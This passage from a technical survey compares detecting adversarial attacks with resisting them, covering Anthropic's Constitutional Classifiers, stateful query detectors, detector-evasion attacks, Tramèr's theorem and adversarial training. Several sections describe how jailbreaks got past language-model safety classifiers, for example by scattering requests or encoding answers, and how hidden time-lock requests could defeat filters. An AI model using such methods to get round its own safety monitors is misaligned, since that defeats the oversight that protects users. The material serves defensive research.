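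This prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a statistically insignificant increase, and required 23.7% more computation. It lowered the success rate of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article that shares the paper's title, reports on a later public demonstration in which people could attack a version of the system for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

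Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. It points out that in real use it could have investigated users who repeatedly set off the alarm and updated the classifiers if it found a weakness. The participants also had an automatic grader that told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. The demonstration is good evidence that a strong detector can fail within a week if it stays fixed and many people attack it. Acting on five days of alarms might have prevented that failure, but nobody tested this.

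*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks found in later testing and describes changes to the design. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request among harmless-looking pieces of text and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model answer in a code that looked harmless without the prompt. The original output classifier judged answers without seeing the prompt, so it could miss both the request and the meaning of the code. These disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, one disguise lowered its accuracy from 74% to 49% and another lowered it to 32%. The gap between the two suggests that attackers may find disguises that weaken the model less.

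The main fix was an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers, so the researchers tried screening every exchange with a classifier that needs less computing and sending only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes while writing its answer, much like w·x in the three-input example. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

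The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' comparison. A "serious attack" is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Detector | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Per thousand attempts | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
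| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost has fallen greatly. In a 2026 article, Anthropic estimates that the new system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious attacks. If the final system were as weak as the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The bounties and some of the questions also changed between rounds, which adds to the uncertainty.

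Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to the new 0.05%. The table lists the older design's refusal rate as 0.073%, and the fall from that figure is about a third.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems in the table. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found some for the third system, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore show how hard the system was for those participants to break, and a more capable attacker may do better.

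The two generations show that a defender can find out how attackers get past a detector and build one that addresses the weakness. They are weaker evidence that a defender can do this quickly, since the papers appeared about a year apart and the second describes a new design as well as new training data. The final detector also depends more on the model than the first did, because its probe reads the internal activity of one particular model. The defender can revise the probe without changing the model but would need to fit a new probe for each new model.

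### What reacting to attacks can guarantee

Biggio and Roli define reactive defence as spotting new attacks quickly, retraining the classifier often on fresh examples, and having people check its decisions. They think it can sometimes work better than preparing only for predicted attacks, although security specialists often regard it as inferior to planning ahead because the defender is always one attack behind. Defenders can also run honeypots, which are services they deliberately expose to collect new attacks.

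Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, proved that under certain conditions a defender who reacts does almost as well as one who planned with full knowledge. They model a company's systems as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as moving from a web server to a database. Reaching some points in the network earns the attacker a reward. The defender divides a budget B among the steps. Spending d on a step adds d/w to the attacker's cost of taking it, where w measures how exposed the step is.

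In each round the defender divides the budget. The attacker, who knows the division, chooses a route, and the defender then learns which steps the route used. The defender knows nothing about the rewards or about steps that no attack has used yet.

The proposed strategy gives each step a weight, multiplies the weight whenever an attack uses the step, and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Suppose two steps are equally exposed and each attack doubles the weight of the step it uses. If attackers have used step A three times and step B once, the weights are 8 and 2, and A receives 80% of the budget. One more attack through B raises its weight to 4, and A's share falls to 67%. In the actual algorithm, the multiplier moves towards 1 over time so the defender doesn't overreact to the latest attack.

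The benchmark is the best fixed division of the budget, chosen by someone who knew the whole system in advance. After T attacks on a system with |E| steps, the attacker's average profit per attack against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against this benchmark by at most

B√(ln|E| / 2T) + B(ln|E| + m) / T,

where m is the average of 1/w. For 100 steps with w = 1, that is 21% of the budget after 100 attacks, 5% after 1,000 and 1.6% after 10,000. A second theorem gives a similar guarantee for the attacker's return, the total reward divided by the total cost.

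A reactive defender can also beat a real planner, who lacks the benchmark's perfect knowledge. Suppose only one of 100 equally exposed targets is worth attacking. A planner who doesn't know which one will spread the budget evenly, so only 1% of it protects that target. The reactive defender learns from the attacks which target it is and shifts the budget there.

Barth and colleagues state several assumptions that their theorem depends on: no single attack is catastrophic, the defender can move the budget without penalty, the defender observes past attacks, and the attacker's cost rises in proportion to the defender's spending. Each assumption can fail in machine learning. One detailed answer about a weapon may do irreversible harm. A detector that learns a new attack may flag more harmless inputs or get worse at recognising old attacks, which is a penalty for moving the budget. The defender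 may learn nothing from an attack that succeeds without setting off an alarm, unless a slower check or an outside report reveals it. And a small improvement to a detector may not make attacks any harder for someone who already has a prompt that works.

The guarantee is also limited because it only compares the reactive defender with the best fixed defence. If every attack takes a new route, the reactive defender will have spent nothing on defending that route. The theorem still holds, but only because a fixed defence would have to spread its budget over so many routes that it would hardly help either. Reacting works when attacks resemble earlier ones, which may be true of spam and of jailbreaks that people copy from each other. It is harder against an attacker who designs a new attack for each detector.

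The theorem requires someone to notice the attacks, but the defence itself need not be a detector. The developer of KataGo, for example, responded to attacks by retraining the program. The theorem is therefore a better argument for monitoring than for relying on an alarm to block attacks.

### Catching the search instead of the finished attack

A defender can sometimes notice an attack before it succeeds, because the search for an adversarial example can produce a series of similar queries. In the three-input example, an attacker with black-box access learned the classifier's weights from four queries: the original input and three copies, each with one number raised by 0.1. Each query looks harmless on its own, but ordinary users rarely send four inputs so alike. A detector that stores past queries and flags any new one within 0.15 of an earlier one would raise an alarm at the second query.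 Such defences are called stateful because they store past queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists their usual parts as a method for summarising each query, a store of earlier queries and a similarity threshold. After an alarm, the system rejects the query or bans the account.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an early detector of this kind for small photographs. A neural network converts each query into 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers even if one is shifted or rotated. The detector measures the average distance from a new query to the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account, and raises an alarm if that average is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images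 would have raised an alarm.

Two standard attacks that use only the model's final answers succeeded every time, but both set off an alarm roughly every 51 queries, almost as soon as the detector had the 50 earlier queries it needs. One needed about 325,000 queries on average and caused 6,377 alarms, and the other needed about 14,700 and caused 288. The protection comes from the cost of accounts, because the system cancels an account after each alarm and an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of them to make one adversarial image.

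Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence with a method they call query blinding. The attacker disguises each query, for instance by rotating or brightening the picture, so that the queries look less alike but the model's answers remain informative. They also trained a neural network to produce such disguises. When the disguises were simple changes to the picture, each successful attack still caused at least 100 alarms on average. Stronger disguises sometimes backfired, because the answers became less informative and the attack needed more queries.

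Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed the detector in *Blacklight* to catch attackers who have many accounts, so it compares each query with those from all users. It turns each image into a fingerprint, a set of short codes, using a one-way function that an attacker cannot easily reverse. Similar images share many codes, so the detector can quickly search a very large store for matches. For most of the attacks they tested, it raised the first alarm within two to six queries.

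*Blacklight* flagged more than 90% of the queries in most attacks. The earlier detector flagged under 2%, because it cleared its memory after each alarm. When the system rejected every flagged query, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%, compared with 78% to 100% under the earlier detector. Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could learn the exact gradient from each query. *Blacklight* detected all the simulated attacks of one type but only 81% of those that used PGD.

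Attackers can adapt by spacing out their queries. In the three-input example, raising each number by 1 instead of 0.1 changes the score by 1, -2 and 3, which reveals the same weights, and no two of the four queries are within 0.15 of each other. This works perfectly only because the classifier is linear. With a deep network, distant queries give a rougher estimate of the gradient, and the attacker needs more of them.

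An attacker can use the alarm to learn how far apart queries must be to avoid detection. If the system rejects flagged queries at once, the attacker can send pairs of images that differ by varying amounts and note which pairs cause a rejection. Each pair can halve the range of possible detection thresholds, so ten pairs narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Chen and colleagues suggest banning an account only after a random number of further queries, which hides the moment of detection. But the system keeps answering the attacker during that delay, so the defender has to choose between withholding answers and withholding information about the alarm.

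Later work was less optimistic about these defences. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) examines several of them, including *Blacklight*, and concludes that they are not yet secure. In malware detection, *MalProtect* (2023) found that attackers who adjusted their programs through repeated queries evaded earlier stateful defences more than 60% of the time in most cases. The average without any stateful defence was a little over 70%, so remembering past queries often added little. The paper's own stateful detector held evasion to about 18% at worst against the same attack, though this result comes from its developers' own test.

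Comparing queries more accurately cannot help if the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and sends only the finished input. Chen and colleagues say that their detector cannot catch this kind of attack, and they propose combining the detector with a form of adversarial training. Without that training, a detector has to recognise the attack from that one input.

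## The case that detecting attacks is as hard as resisting them

A detector that judges one input at a time computes a decision from that input, as a classifier does. Sceptics infer that an attacker who can fool the classifier can fool the detector by the same means, by adding evasion of the detector to the attack's objective. If they are right, a defender who adds a detector still has to make a model robust, and has two models to defend instead of one.

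### A detector for the three-input example

The classifier with weights (1, -2, 3) gives the input (1, 1, 0.5) a score of 0.5, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers that to -0.1. Attackers who change the input as little as possible end up just past zero, where the class flips. A defender might therefore flag every score between -0.2 and 0.2, which would catch this attack.

An attacker who knows about the detector can use a budget of 0.12 instead. The input becomes (0.88, 1.12, 0.38) and the score falls to 0.88 - 2.24 + 1.14 = -0.22. The classifier outputs "negative", and the detector doesn't flag the input because the score is outside the flagged band. The detector has only raised the budget the attacker needs from 0.083 to about 0.117.

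The detector also flags harmless inputs whose scores happen to lie near zero. For example, it flags the input (1, 1, 0.35), which scores 0.05, although nobody has altered it. Widening the band of flagged scores makes attacks harder but causes the detector to flag more inputs like this one. The band can extend to just under 0.5 on either side of zero before the detector flags the original input too. At that width, the attacker must lower the score by about 1.0, which takes a budget of 0.167, twice what the classifier withstands without a detector.

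*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* applies the same idea to real images. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops close to the boundary, so the defender can attack the result and push it back across with a tiny second change. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the size of this second change separates attacked from unaltered images perfectly in the limit as the original attack runs longer. In tests on photographs, the detector ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than an unaltered one up to 99.73% of the time. But the proof depends on the attacker stopping at the boundary. An attacker who can accept a slightly larger change can go past it, and the paper does not claim that the detector is impossible to bypass.

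### Adding the alarm to the attacker's goal

An attacker who can compute gradients can pursue both aims at once by minimising

L(x′) + λ·g(x′)

over all altered inputs x′ within the budget. L is low when the classifier gives the wrong class that the attacker wants. The detector's output, g, is positive when it raises an alarm, and the weight λ sets the relative importance of the two aims.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a neural network to tell natural images from adversarial ones. Three used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much each pattern varies across the data. Two applied statistical tests, one blurred the image, and one switched off random parts of the classifier.

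Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know they were there, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the developers had. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of harmless images.

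An attacker with full knowledge of the detector can treat "adversarial" as one more class. Suppose the classifier's highest class score is 8 and the detector's output is d. The attacker gives the extra class a score of 8 × (1 + d). If d is 0.25, the extra class scores 10 and wins, which means the detector has raised an alarm. If d is -0.25, it scores 6 and the ordinary class wins. The attacker then runs a standard attack on this larger classifier, aiming for one of the ordinary wrong classes. If the attack succeeds, it has fooled both the classifier and the detector.

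With full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors. The table gives the average change they needed, measured as straight-line distance, for some of them.

| What the detector examines | Images | Change without the detector | Change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image, through an extra "adversarial" class | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| The image, through a separate network | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
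| The classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| How typical the image's features are of its class | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are off | Handwritten digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are off | CIFAR-10 | About 0.2 | 1.1 |

People begin to notice changes to the digits at about 3.8. On CIFAR-10, every altered image still looked like the original. Partial knowledge was nearly as useful to the attacker as full knowledge. Carlini and Wagner fooled the extra-class detector 98% of the time by using a copy of it trained on different data, with changes only 4% larger than they needed against an undefended model.

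Some detectors relied on a quirk of the data. One worked on the digits because their edge pixels are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks leave small values there. An attacker can leave those pixels unchanged, and the difference did not exist in colour photographs. The detector that looked for untypical features failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the time, the attacked image was more typical of its new class than the original image had been of the correct one. Carlini and Wagner concluded that there was no known property that all adversarial examples have and natural images lack.

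The detector that switches off random parts of the network was the hardest to beat. Carlini and Wagner's extra-class attack failed against it, and it caught 60% of the altered images. They then attacked many fixed copies of the network together, each with different parts switched off, and 98% of the altered images evaded detection. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and thought randomness was the most promising direction for later work.

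### When the two goals pull apart

A detector can seem robust because the attacker has chosen a poor value of λ. In the three-input example, L can be the score s, which the attacker wants to lower, and g can be 0.2 - |s|, which is positive inside the flagged band. With λ = 0.5, the combined loss falls steadily as the score drops from 0.5 to -0.22, and the attack succeeds. With λ = 2, the loss starts at -0.1, rises to 0.4 as the score approaches zero, and falls below its starting value only on the far side of zero. An attack that only takes steps that lower the loss will therefore raise the score, moving away from the wrong class. A defender who tested only with λ = 2 would think the detector robust, although an attack with a budget of 0.12 can defeat it.

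Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, removed λ. Their simpler method works on one goal at a time. It lowers the classifier's loss until the class is wrong, then works only on the detector for as long as the class stays wrong. In the linear example, this takes the score below zero and then past -0.2. The method avoids what they call perturbation waste, where an attack uses up its allowed perturbation making an image look less and less suspicious to the detector while the classifier still gets it right.

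On real networks, the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes the one before. Suppose moving along (1, 1) fools the classifier fastest and moving along (-1, 0) lowers the detector's output fastest. A step along (1, 1) would then raise the detector's output. Removing the part of the step that lies along the detector's direction leaves (0, 1), which still helps fool the classifier and, for a small step, doesn't change the detector's output.

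Bryniarski and colleagues used these methods on four detectors from leading conferences that nobody had yet broken. The classifiers' accuracy fell to 0%, and the detectors did worse than random guessing. One of the four defences plants "honeypots" in the classifier during training, which are patterns that an attack following the gradient should find first. Its detector recognises the traces these patterns leave inside the network. Its developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The new attack succeeded every time under the same limit on changes to the image, with the detector set to flag 5% of harmless images. The developers confirmed that the altered images evaded their detector.

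One response is to harden the detector the way defenders harden classifiers. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains a detector against attacks that try to fool both it and the classifier, including the method of Bryniarski and colleagues. This may produce a better detector, but it also supports the sceptics, because the detector needs adversarial training of its own.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

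Tramèr (2021) argues in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone who has a robust detector can use it to build a robust classifier. This argument is more general than breaking individual detectors, which doesn't prove that the next one will break.

The theorem concerns a system that either assigns an image a class or rejects it. The system is robust on an image x, up to distance ε, if it assigns x the correct class y and either assigns y to or rejects every altered version of x within distance ε. A system that rejects everything is not robust by this definition, because it never classifies x itself.

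Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects an image. Given an image z, it runs the original system and returns the system's class if there is one. If the system rejects z, the classifier searches all images within distance ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and returns the class the system gives that image. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose an attacker alters x by at most ε/2 to make z. If the system accepts z, the answer must be y, because z is within distance ε of x. If the system rejects z, the search must succeed, because x lies within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. The search may find some other image p, but p is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so p is at most ε from x. The system gives the class y to every image it accepts within that distance, so the classifier is correct whichever image the search finds.

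In the linear example, the detector with a band from -0.2 to 0.2 withstands a budget of 0.116, so the new classifier should withstand half that, 0.058. An attack of that size lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.152, and the detector rejects the result. The classifier then searches within 0.058 of the attacked input, which covers scores from -0.196 to 0.5. The detector rejects all scores in that range below 0.2, so the search can return only positive inputs.

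The argument comes from error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer valid message. Detection therefore handles more errors than correction, but only twice as many.

The theorem also has a converse. A defender with a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can build a detector that is robust up to ε, by rejecting any input that has a differently classified point within ε/2. If an altered image z gets past this detector, the classifier gives every point within ε/2 of z the same class as z, including the point halfway between z and the original. That point is also within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier gives it the correct class, and therefore gives z the correct class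 too. This construction lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, because it also rejects unaltered images that lie too near a boundary.

### A check on published detectors

Tramèr illustrates the consequence with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that defence A, a classifier, has 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range. The second is that defence B, which can reject inputs, achieves 90% at 8/255. The best classifier at the time managed about 79% at 4/255, so other researchers would have doubted the claim about A. They would have been less suspicious of the claim about B, since many people thought detection was easier. But the theorem implies that the two claims are equally strong, if we ignore the amount of computation required.

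He then examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much better than any known. Miller and colleagues (2019), for example, claimed 75% accuracy for their detector on CIFAR-10 at a straight-line distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another paper claimed success on handwritten digits at a distance larger than the average gap between one digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often replace the digit with another one. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later work broke many of them. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two papers whose claims implied no breakthrough, though passing this check does not make a claim correct.

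Certified defences are useful to compare because their developers prove a minimum accuracy, which can't be overestimated by using a weak attack. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. In practice, the option to reject inputs gave about the same accuracy at twice the budget, as the theorem predicts.

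### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof may be impossible to run. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a search within 4/255 must consider nine brightness levels for most of them, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. The search can stop at the first image the detector accepts, but a strict detector might reject nearly all of them, and no known method is guaranteed to find an accepted one quickly. A practical detector could therefore exist even if no practical classifier does.

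Tramèr doubts that this is how detectors succeed, because nobody knew how to turn extra computing into a more robust classifier. Robustness seemed to be limited by a lack of data instead. Adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 images used in training, and falls short only on new ones. The classifier he constructs from a detector needs no more training data than the detector did, so it would be a breakthrough even if it ran slowly. His doubt is a judgement about the state of research, which the theorem doesn't prove. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) have since weakened the case for it somewhat in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* They prove that, for specially constructed tasks and under cryptographic assumptions, computing after the input arrives can make a defence strictly stronger.

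The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two small changes combined are no larger than the sum of their sizes. Sticker attacks on images don't meet this condition, because an attacker can put two small stickers in opposite corners, and no single small sticker can make both changes. The theorem applies even less to prompts, because a jailbreak can be worded nothing like the plain request, and there may be no "correct class" to recover. The theorem therefore gives no direct reason to doubt the language-model detectors described earlier, although an attacker can still make evading the detector part of the goal.

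The argument also does not cover defences that use more than the input. A stateful detector, for example, judges a series of queries. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) proposed this for machine learning, based on similar checks in digital watermarking. Tramèr's definition of robustness counts every harmful input, whether or not anyone can find it. A detector with a secret key might have many such inputs and still be safe in use, if nobody without the key can find them.

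The theorem still applies when the detector is revised, because each version is a fixed system while it is in use. But a revision can make the attacker start again. That may be a small burden for an attacker with full access, since Bryniarski and colleagues needed only minutes on one graphics processor for their CIFAR-10 attacks. The burden is much larger for an attacker who has to learn about each new version through queries, especially one who loses an account with every alarm.

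### Detectors with a secret

Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only the key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed building defences for classifiers on the same principle. It set aside the white-box case, in which the attacker also has the key.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of this kind. It makes a second version of each image by rounding every pixel to a nearby prime number, using a secret bit for each pixel to decide whether to round up or down. If pixel values run from 0 to 100, a value of 38 becomes 37 if the bit is 0 and 41 if it is 1. The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours among reference images twice, once using the classifier's internal features and once using the rounded pixels.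 It then measures how much the two sets of neighbours differ in their distances and classes. An attack should move the image towards a wrong class in the classifier's features but not in the rounded pixels.

The detector distinguished clean from attacked images with more than 95% accuracy on 12 of 13 standard attacks. Its accuracy on the other, blurring, was 85.7%, because blurring distorts both versions in similar ways. Kaul and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks for an attacker who knows everything except the secret bits. These attacks try to reduce the disagreement across the possible values of those bits, and they lowered detection to between 84% and 90% on three sets of small images.

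Tramèr's check can be applied to the 97.8% accuracy that Kaul and colleagues report against PGD. Suppose that figure came from equal numbers of clean and attacked images at a budget of 8/255, and that the classifier gets 95% of clean images right. The false-alarm and miss rates then add up to 4.4%, which leaves at least 90.6% accuracy under attack. If that held against every possible change, it would imply a classifier far above the 79% that Tramèr used for comparison. The same calculation for the adaptive results gives between 63% and 75%, which would imply an unremarkable classifier. Either the secret hides harmful inputs that exist, or stronger attacks would lower the figures again, and tests by the detector's own developers can't determine which.

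The theorem behind the word "provable" in the title guarantees a gap between the disagreement scores of clean and attacked images, but its formula allows the gap to be zero. The theorem ensures a positive gap only if the attack disturbs the classifier's features enough, and it relies on assumptions about how those features respond to small changes. The bits must also stay secret. A detector that answers queries may reveal information about them, though a defender who suspected a leak could draw new ones.

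Some keyed detectors check for tampering without judging how the data looks. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) proposes signing the lists of numbers that a language-model system stores to represent its documents. Any later change to a list invalidates its signature, however natural the new numbers look. This works because the defender once had a trusted original. It fails if the attacker has the signing key or gets a malicious list signed, and it can't be used on a photograph or prompt from a stranger, because the defender has no original to compare it to.

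### Limits on filters for language models

Attackers can also use secrets. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers.

One kind of puzzle asks for the result of squaring a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder each time after dividing by N, the product of two secret primes. With N = 55 and a start of 2, the results are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, then 16 again. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out, without doing every squaring, that 1,000 squarings give the same result as four, which is 31. A realistic N is hundreds of digits long, and solvers who don't know its primes have no known shortcut, so they must do every squaring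 in turn.

In the construction, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The attacker then generates an ordinary-looking prompt, using the puzzle in place of the random numbers that would normally determine its wording. The model recovers the puzzle from the prompt, solves it and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

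The theorem applies only if the filter is significantly faster than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, since a defender with a trusted filter as capable as the model could use the filter in the model's place. Two further theorems also cover slower filters, with any polynomial running time, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a shared secret or a public key. A fourth concerns filters on the model's answers, and holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It applies where harm is hard to judge from the answer, and it uses a definition of harm chosen for the proof. It does not cover a filter that looks for plainly written instructions for a weapon.

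These theorems show that such models can exist, but nobody has shown that a deployed chatbot would unlock a request hidden like this, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. Still, the underlying weakness, a filter that can do less than the model it guards, has already appeared in practice, when disguised requests got past Anthropic's original output classifier. Those disguises made the model less accurate, which the attack in the theorem does not do.

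Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues later added has that access, so this conclusion does not apply to it. The model must decode a hidden request before acting on it, and the probe can examine the result without repeating the work. An attacker may still be able to make the model decode the request without leaving a trace that the probe recognises, which would again mean fooling two models at once.

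## The case for defences that change the decision

A filter can only let an answer through or stop it. That suits a chatbot, because withholding an answer usually does little harm, but other systems can't stop so easily. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second, and if its detector finds tampering in the camera images, the car still has to brake, turn or carry on. The alarm doesn't show which of these is safe. A Go program that doesn't move loses the game. A software agent that halts while moving a customer's records may leave them split between two places.

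People who favour defences that keep the system's output correct or safe under attack think that detection leaves the harder half of the problem unsolved. *Learning to Cope with Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Havens and colleagues, 2019) calls it a "crude" defence for an agent to raise a warning or shut itself down. Defenders can instead train the model on attacks, add random noise and prove a limit on what any attack can then achieve, or restrict what the system can do.

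### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the main defence without detection to have survived re-evaluation. It looks for the model weights θ that minimise

the average over (x, y) of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all δ within the budget ε.

Here x is a training image, y its correct class, δ the attacker's change and L a measure of the model's error. Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of x the attacker could make, whereas ordinary training minimises it on x itself.

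For a linear classifier, the trainer can compute the worst case directly. In the running example, with weights (1, -2, 3), a budget of 0.1 could lower the score of (1, 1, 0.5) from 0.5 to -0.1. The weights (0.2, 0.1, 0.4) also give this input a score of 0.5, but the same budget can lower it only to 0.43. Adversarial training therefore moves the classifier towards weights like these.

The second classifier is more robust but may do worse on other inputs. It gives (1, 1, 0.2) a score of 0.38, where the first gives -0.4. If "negative" is the correct class, the second classifier gets this input wrong even without an attack. If the budget also exceeds 0.15, some error is unavoidable, because an attacker could turn both (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0.2) into (1, 1, 0.35), and a classifier has to assign that input a single class.

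For a deep network, the trainer has to search for the worst case. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current model, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. The adversarial examples therefore change along with the model, unlike a fixed collection. With ten PGD steps, each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

More training can make a network less accurate under attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose accuracy under attack on new images peaked shortly after epoch 100, when the trainers first reduced the size of the updates, and then fell as training continued.

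RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its organisers also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, according to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it. On CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but no attacked ones. An adversarially trained model from 2018 gets 87.14% of unaltered images and 44.04% of attacked ones right. The top-ranked model, from 2024, was trained with 300 million synthetic images and gets 93.68% and 73.71% right.

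The second-ranked model did better than the first against AutoAttack, with 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowered that to 73.10%. So these figures also depend on how hard people have tried to break each model. Still, a drop of about two percentage points is far smaller than the drop to zero that adapted attacks caused in defences that merely hid their gradients. Progress has been slower on harder images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top entry on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of ordinary images and 42.66% of attacked ones correctly.

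To measure how much ordinary accuracy models lose in gaining this robustness, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the leaderboard with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The last column of the table gives the average loss.

| Images | Budget | Robust models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
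| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for each number | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 for each number | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 for each number | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half of these comparisons use a related design because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14 points. The choice of comparison also matters for the best models. The top CIFAR-10 model is 1.1 points behind the ordinary network on the leaderboard but 5.8 points behind the best undefended classifier Bunzel lists, which reaches 99.5%.

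Whether that is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose the undefended classifier gets 99.5% of ordinary images right and every attacked image wrong. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model does better only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images. If they alter one in 10,000, an error under attack would have to be nearly 800 times as harmful as an ordinary error for the robust model to be the better choice. That may be true of a security gate, but it is unlikely for software that sorts holiday photographs.

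### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training gives no proof that a better attack won't succeed, but randomised smoothing gives one for changes up to a certain size. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, classifies them all and returns the most common class.

Suppose the classifier puts a noisy copy in class A with probability pA, and in the next most likely class with probability pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that A stays the most likely class after any change to the image shorter, in straight-line distance, than

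R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) - Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is -1.28. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

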